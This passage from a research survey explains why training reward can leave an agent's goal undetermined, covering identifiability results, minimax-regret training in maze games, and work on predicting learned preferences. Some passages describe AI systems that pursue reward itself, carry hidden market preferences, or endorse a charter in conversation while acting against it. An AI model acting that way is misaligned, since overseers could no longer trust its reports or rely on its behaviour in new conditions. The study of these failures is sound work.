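| Only keys | 1.8 | 0 | 86% | 86% |

The second room gives the value of the key alone, and the equation from the first room then gives the value of the chest. If the agent picks up the key half the time, as it would if it didn't care, the observer can discard both rival reward functions.

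Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent has the same reward function in two suitably different environments, its behaviour in both determines that function up to a constant. The environments are different enough if any change to the reward function, other than adding a constant, would change the agent's behaviour in at least one of them. Two environments with the same layout may also suffice if the agent discounts the future at a different rate in each.

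In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into one that a computer can check. The observer stacks the two environments' tables of transition probabilities into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The reward function is identifiable if the rank is one less than twice the number of situations. In a grid of 100 squares, it was enough to compare a version where 20% of moves went to a random neighbouring square with one where 40% did.

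Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. Suppose the situation includes an *exogenous variable*, one that the agent's actions don't affect, like the wind or (for a small investor) the stock market. Any value that the agent places on this variable alone never affects its choices, so observing those choices can't reveal it.

The observer may still be able to predict what the agent will do. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid where wind pushes the agent, and combined the behaviour of four experts who acted under different wind patterns. The reward function they recovered was wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new wind pattern. Their general condition for this is that watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward function any further, in which case all the remaining candidates recommend the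 same behaviour there.

This makes the designers' task easier in one respect, because they only need to settle the parts of an agent's goal that affect its behaviour in the conditions where it will be used. But a variable that was exogenous throughout training may not remain so. A trading agent that never moved the market in training could have any preference about share prices, and that preference would first matter when the agent managed enough money to influence them.

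### From watching an agent to training one

In all these results, an observer learns about an agent whose goal is fixed. The same environments are also useful in training, where the designers fix the reward and the training method changes the agent. If an agent collects keys in a room without a chest, an observer can tell that it wants keys for their own sake. Collecting them also wastes time, so if the designers include the room in training, this agent earns less reward than one that wants only chests.

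However, an observer can learn a lot from a mistake that loses the agent almost no reward. Watching the agent go out of its way for a useless key could be enough to reject the hypothesis that it cares only about chests. But training responds only to the lost reward, and the delay from such a detour may reduce reward too little to change the agent. Even a large loss of reward doesn't determine how the agent changes. It could stop wanting keys, or it could learn to leave them alone in rooms without chests and go on wanting them everywhere else.

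How often the separating situations occur therefore matters a great deal. CoinRun pays 10 points for the coin. If the coin is away from the end of the level in 2% of training levels, an agent that ignores it loses at most

$$0.02\times 10=0.2$$

points per level on average, out of a possible 10. In one of those rare levels, though, it can lose all 10. A training method that looks only at the average sees a nearly perfect agent, while one that looks at the worst case sees an agent that fails completely.

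### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues based their method on this difference. Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average reward. Their alternative minimizes the *maximum expected regret*:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, and Λ is a distribution of levels. The expression in brackets is the regret in one level. An adversary chooses the distribution where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. If the agent runs past coins, the adversary can keep moving the coin until the agent stops running past it. The designers don't have to know in advance which proxy the agent has learned.

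The adversary selects levels for high regret rather than low reward because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese in a maze, every policy scores zero, so an adversary that minimized reward would fill training with such mazes. Regret in these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

Two theorems compare the methods. Both assume that training finds a policy within a tolerance ε of its objective's best value, since real training is never perfect. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the proxy from the intended goal. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training may return a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in levels that don't separate the goals, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. If a share β of the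 levels in use separates the goals, and the policy loses more than C in each of them, its average loss across the levels in use is more than βC.

In the CoinRun example, a tolerance of 2% would let the wrong agent through. But Koch and colleagues' agents mostly went for the coin when it was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, so real training can do better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem describes which policies training permits and doesn't account for any inductive bias that makes some of them more likely.

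According to the second theorem, every policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward after training. A policy that can see which level it is in can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. Conversely, any policy within ε of optimal on every possible mixture is within ε of the minimax optimum.

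The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about its level. Some regret is then unavoidable, because no policy can act correctly in two levels that look the same but require different actions. If the largest unavoidable regret is 0.3, for example, reducing a regret of 0.3 in other levels doesn't improve the training objective, even where the agent could easily do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of the objective that could address this.

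### How well the method worked in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. In the first, the mouse has to find cheese, which is in the top left corner in most training levels. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the researchers encoded the dish six times in the mouse's observations to make the agent more likely to learn it as a proxy goal. The third is their version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on separating levels.

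No practical method can search all possible levels for the worst ones, so two methods approximate the search. One stores 4,096 levels from the ordinary training distribution that have high estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels by adding or removing walls or moving objects. In the main experiments, none of these edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one, but ACCEL could copy a separating level once it had found one. Both methods took roughly twice as much computing time as ordinary training.

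The results depended on how the researchers estimated regret. The most accurate method used a search algorithm to compute the best possible score in each maze. With these exact values, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. Ordinary training had needed 1% to 10% of levels to separate them.

Exact values are available only when someone has already solved the task, so the researchers also tried estimating regret as the agent's best score so far in a level minus its current average. This still worked well when the goal was cheese. With cheese in the corner, both methods succeeded with either kind of estimate when 1 level in 100 was a separating level. But in the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with the best-score estimate did worse than ordinary training. Separating levels there contain many keys and few chests, so an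 agent rarely gets a high score by luck. If it has never done well in a level, its best score is close to its average, so the estimated regret is close to zero and the method discards one of the levels the agent most needs.

Every method also became less reliable as separating levels grew rarer. When the researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze, some agents found it in most positions but ignored it in a few.

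Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that the approach will improve as AI systems become more capable, since a better adversary should be better at finding or building revealing levels. That seems plausible for tasks that people can simulate well. But an adversary can only search the levels it has access to, and the theorem gives no guarantee about situations outside them.

### Predicting what an agent will do in new conditions

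In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much a trained agent's past behaviour can reveal about how it will act in untested conditions. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment but may be wrong about what happens after an intervention. At first they also assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function.

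Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The observer knows how often each treatment makes patients healthy, and how this relates to their blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In training, 40% of patients had this level naturally. Treatment B made all of these patients healthy, and treatment A made half of them healthy.

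For the other 60%, the data don't show what would happen if someone changed their blood pressure. At one extreme none of them would become healthy, and at the other they all would. The overall success rate after the intervention could therefore be anywhere in these ranges:

$$\text{B}: 0.4 \text{ to } 1.0 \qquad\qquad \text{A}: 0.2 \text{ to } 0.8$$

So B's advantage over A, according to the AI's model, could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the AI might prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the training data equally well. B succeeds with 80% of patients and A with 20% in the first model, while B succeeds with 40% and A with 80% in the second. In general, the observer can rule out a decision only if its highest possible utility is below the lowest possible utility of another decision.

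Testing in several environments narrows these ranges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new conditions will set both a patient's blood pressure and diet to particular values. Only 20% of patients in the original data had both values, and the observer knows nothing about the other 80%. Even if B makes all of that 20% healthy and A none, B might succeed with as few as 20% of patients under the new conditions, and A with as many as 80%. In a second environment, everyone's diet is already set to the right value, and 60% of patients have the right blood pressure. If B makes all of these patients healthy and A none, B will succeed with at least 60% under the new conditions and A with at most 40%. The observer can then rule out A, provided the AI's model is also correct about the second environment.

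The observer has to know what will change, though. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and nobody specifies how, past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

So far the uncertainty has come from the agent's beliefs, and a proxy goal adds to it. Suppose that the medical AI has learned its own notion of a healthy patient, which may differ from the designers' measure. The observer assumes that whenever the designers' measure indicates health, the AI's notion agrees with a probability of at least α. The lower limits on the AI's preference are then

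$$\text{B over A}: 0.4\alpha-1 \qquad\qquad \text{A over B}: 0.2\alpha-1$$

With α = 0.9, these are −0.64 and −0.82, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the observer knows the utility function. With α = 0, both are −1, the lowest possible value on this scale, so the observer has learned nothing.

Even with α = 1, the value for B over A is only −0.6, still below −0.4. The assumption is that the AI approves of every patient the designers consider healthy, but it may also approve of some sick patients. To recover the original limits, the observer would also need evidence about outcomes the designers dislike.

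### When variety does not separate the goals

Much of the variety in training improves an agent's skill without affecting which goal it learns. The sphere agent's varied training made it better at following partners, but none of those partners took the wrong route. The altered mazes in ACCEL show the same thing. Rearranging the walls creates new navigation problems, but if the cheese is always in the corner, none of them penalizes an agent for going to the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even though the original training levels had no cases that separated reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

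Designers have to be able to make the change that separates the goals. In a game, they can move the cheese with a line of code. It is much harder to arrange a realistic situation in which an agent could influence a financial market, or to anticipate that such a situation will matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that designers can train in the revealing levels once something has identified them, even if the designers don't know beforehand which levels those are.

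They also assume that the reward is correct in those levels. This is demanding because a scoring rule is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, and because an examiner can't correctly score truths that only the agent can check. If the reward is wrong, searching for high regret could do harm. A method that estimates regret from the engineer's scores would rate the honest code checker as failing badly on programs whose faults the engineer misses, and would give it more of those programs until it changed.

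Correct scoring doesn't help against every proxy, either. The coding agent in Mallen and Shlegeris's example might want reward itself. In any new environment that the designers score perfectly, such an agent will do exactly what they want, so its regret there is zero. It would act differently from what they want only in a situation they scored incorrectly, and training in that situation would strengthen the wrong behaviour.

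## What settled the goal in 298 maze agents

Reward and a correct causal model can both leave several goals open, but a trained agent still acts in a particular way when conditions change. To find out what determines that behavior, Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes, recorded which objects each agent learned to reach and in what order, and then gave the agents choices they had never faced in training.

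### Mazes with coloured shapes

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which about a fifth of the squares are walls. It contains a goal object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), so there are 12 possible goals. Reaching the object earns 1 point and ends the episode, and every other step subtracts 0.1 points. The agent sees the maze as a picture, and its network has 4.8 million adjustable, initially random numbers.

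Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps on one goal each. They then copied these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of eight second goals, all of them red or black. This gave 96 two-stage agents, so the first analysis covered 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that looked different from the goal and did not affect the reward.

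In the tests, each maze contained two objects. There were 24 kinds of object, some with a colour (green) or shape (circle or hollow diamond) that no goal had had before. Every agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs for 100 episodes, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

An agent that trains on a red cross with no distractor gets the same reward whether its goal is red things, crosses, red crosses or any object. The reward is always correct, and a perfect causal model of the training mazes would serve each of these goals equally well.

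### Preferences that fit together

The agents might simply have behaved erratically with unfamiliar pairs. To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent using the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

Suppose a red cross scores 200 points more than a blue ring, and the ring scores 200 more than a black plus. The agent should then choose the cross over the ring, and the ring over the plus, 76% of the time each. The cross is 400 points ahead of the plus, so the agent should choose it over the plus 91% of the time. An agent that usually chose the plus over the cross would have circular preferences, which no set of scores could describe.

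Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required the choices to be this consistent, because the agents without distractors had never had to choose between two objects. The scores only describe behaviour and don't imply that the network contains a list of them.

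### What the agents went for

To compare features, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Colour had also mattered more in the earlier maze with a yellow gem and a red line. Whether shape or colour matters more seems to depend on the particular shape and colour.

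Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went to blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward for 3 million steps.

An existing preference also made it harder for an agent to learn a new one. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. An agent that already goes for red things will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses, so it misses little reward and training has little to correct. The learning curves fit this explanation. Reward often fell when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but it didn't fall at all in some cases where the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

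Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food after a sound learns little about a light that later accompanies the sound. Brown and Young based their method partly on a 1972 model of this kind of learning.

### Simulating how a preference forms

The method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training, without running the agent's network. It works as follows:

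1. Ten numbers, the latent variables **w**, stand for the agent. There is one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and all ten start at the same value.
2. A table of numbers S, the *saliency matrix*, converts the latent variables into values for the features. It determines how fast the simulated agent comes to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature affects the others. The value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
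3. To simulate a training stage, the method changes **w** in 100 small steps, each of which increases the objective

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches the goal, and h(p) measures how uncertain this outcome is. The number τ controls how far the simulated agent stays from perfect reliability. If there is a distractor, the formula for p also includes its value. A second stage starts from the values of **w** that the first stage produced.

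4. The final values give the probability that the agent reaches object a when object b is also present:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

The 1 represents the option of reaching neither.

5. Brown and Young compare these predictions with the real agents' choices and adjust S, τ and the common starting value to reduce the error. That makes 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share.

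Without a distractor, a simulated stage that runs to completion makes the smallest change to **w** that brings the goal's value to 1/τ, then stops. Old preferences persist in the simulation because such a stage changes only what it needs to make the new goal valuable, and nothing specifically removes the rest.

The table shows the values of three features after a few training histories, calculated from the fitted numbers. A fully learned goal has a value of 1. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all values start at zero and that every stage runs to completion.

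| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42, so the second stage only has to add the remaining 0.58. About two thirds of that goes to the cross shape, which ends up at 0.25 instead of the 0.67 it would have reached without the first stage. Reversing the two stages leaves the cross shape at 0.58, so agents trained on the same two goals can end up with different preferences. Brown and Young also found strong order effects in the real agents, but only when the two goals shared a feature.

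To turn these values into choices, we multiply them by 1/τ, about 1.43. If an agent trained only on the red cross is then offered a blue cross and a red plus, it should reach the cross first 49% of the time, the plus first 31% of the time and neither 20% of the time.

### How well the predictions worked

The hardest tests used kinds of training that the method had not been fitted on. The table gives the average error as a KL divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones and is zero for perfect predictions.

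| Prediction method | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but ignoring the first stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, so the agents' preferences depended on their earlier training. Ignoring the order made little difference on average, though order mattered a lot for some pairs of goals.

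When Brown and Young fitted the method to all the data, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that weren't near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when they considered only the relative preference between the two objects, without the option of reaching neither. The method's accuracy is limited by its assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092, compared with 0.151 for the method on the same data.

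### Equal in training, different in use

The same problem is well known in machine learning outside the study of goals. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on these.

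One of their examples has a fully correct causal structure. In a standard epidemic model, the early growth in infections depends only on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (one divided by the length of the illness). If infections grow by 0.2 per day, the transmission rate could be 0.3 with an illness of 10 days, or 0.7 with an illness of 2 days. Both fit the early data, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 5% in the second.

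D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between training and use. For example, doctors' ink marks around suspicious moles help a classifier in training but won't be there when it is used. Two identically trained models should fail in the same way when there is such a conflict, but they can differ when the training procedure is underspecified.

Newer and larger systems have the same problem. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times with different seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on speech like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection of recordings. The version that did best on familiar speech did worst on the other recordings.

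Brown and Young trained each maze agent with only one seed. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. That is reasonable for average effects, but one run per agent doesn't show how much an individual agent might differ if retrained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A method that predicts the usual result of a training history would miss that agent.

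Larger models may depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the word predictions of larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But similar word predictions don't guarantee similar choices in a situation new to both models.

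### Undetermined by reward, but partly predictable

The maze agents show that a goal can be predictable even when reward doesn't determine it. If we know only that an agent earns full reward for reaching a red diamond, we can't tell whether it wants red things or diamonds. We can make a good guess if we also know how its network learns about colours and shapes, and what it trained on before.

Developers can use this kind of knowledge, which the proof by Friedl and colleagues assumes they lack. Suppose they want the agent to pursue diamonds. Training on the red diamond alone gives fitted values of 0.56 for red and 0.44 for diamonds. Training on a black diamond first changes these to about 0.25 and 0.75. This is varied training spread over time, since an agent that wanted only red things would have failed the first stage.

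But being able to predict which goal an agent will learn doesn't make that goal the intended one, so the argument that goals are underdetermined still holds. The question is now whether the inductive bias and training history happen to favour what the designers want. Brown and Young didn't measure what their agents understood, so the experiments don't test the argument's claim about causal knowledge.

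Predictions also require evidence from situations where the goals lead to different behavior. Brown and Young needed about 82,000 test results to fit their method, all from mazes where agents had to choose between objects. Developers who can build such tests could often include them in training instead. The method is more useful where results from experiments that are easy to run carry over to harder ones, as they did from one-stage to two-stage agents. The method also needs a complete list of the features an agent's goal might depend on.

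### From mazes to language models

The specific preferences surely don't carry over to other agents, because the strong preference for crosses and the weak preference for black depend on the pictures and the type of network. The coherence of the preferences may not carry over either. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models choose more consistently between described outcomes, and that a utility function fits their choices better.

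Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this more strictly. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and compared each version with the same unrelated alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in only 41.3% of cases, or 58.6% when it could reason first, and a smaller model in the same family did better. One small drop in how often the model chose a better version counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean the choices were random. But they suggest that a list of scores might describe a language model less well than it describes a maze agent.

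There is better evidence that earlier training persists. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to give survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in eleven proportions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture removed the political leaning, but training on an even mixture of preferred and rejected answers left it almost unchanged. The most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. As in the mazes, the effect of a training stage depended on what came before it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models that behave alike can respond differently to the same further training because their late pretraining differed.

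Some of this behaviour is predictable across models. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine. The rate of unsafe answers on the training subject helped predict the rate on other subjects, even for a model they had left out of the fit (median R² was 0.67, where 1 is perfect). Unlike Brown and Young, they had to measure the trained model's behaviour first. Changing only the last few layers of a network made unsafe advice spread less to other subjects, so developers have some control over this inductive bias.

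The closest parallel to the maze experiments is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. It can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly and ignores cost, or it can choose the cheapest crew. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The earlier documents settled which motive the models acted on. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second maximized profit 92% of the time.

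But the effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the first group followed the charter only 13% of the time but still endorsed it in conversation. A few examples might therefore be enough to correct an unwanted motive if they are well chosen, or to displace a good one if they are flawed.

The training method mattered too. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used worked examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.
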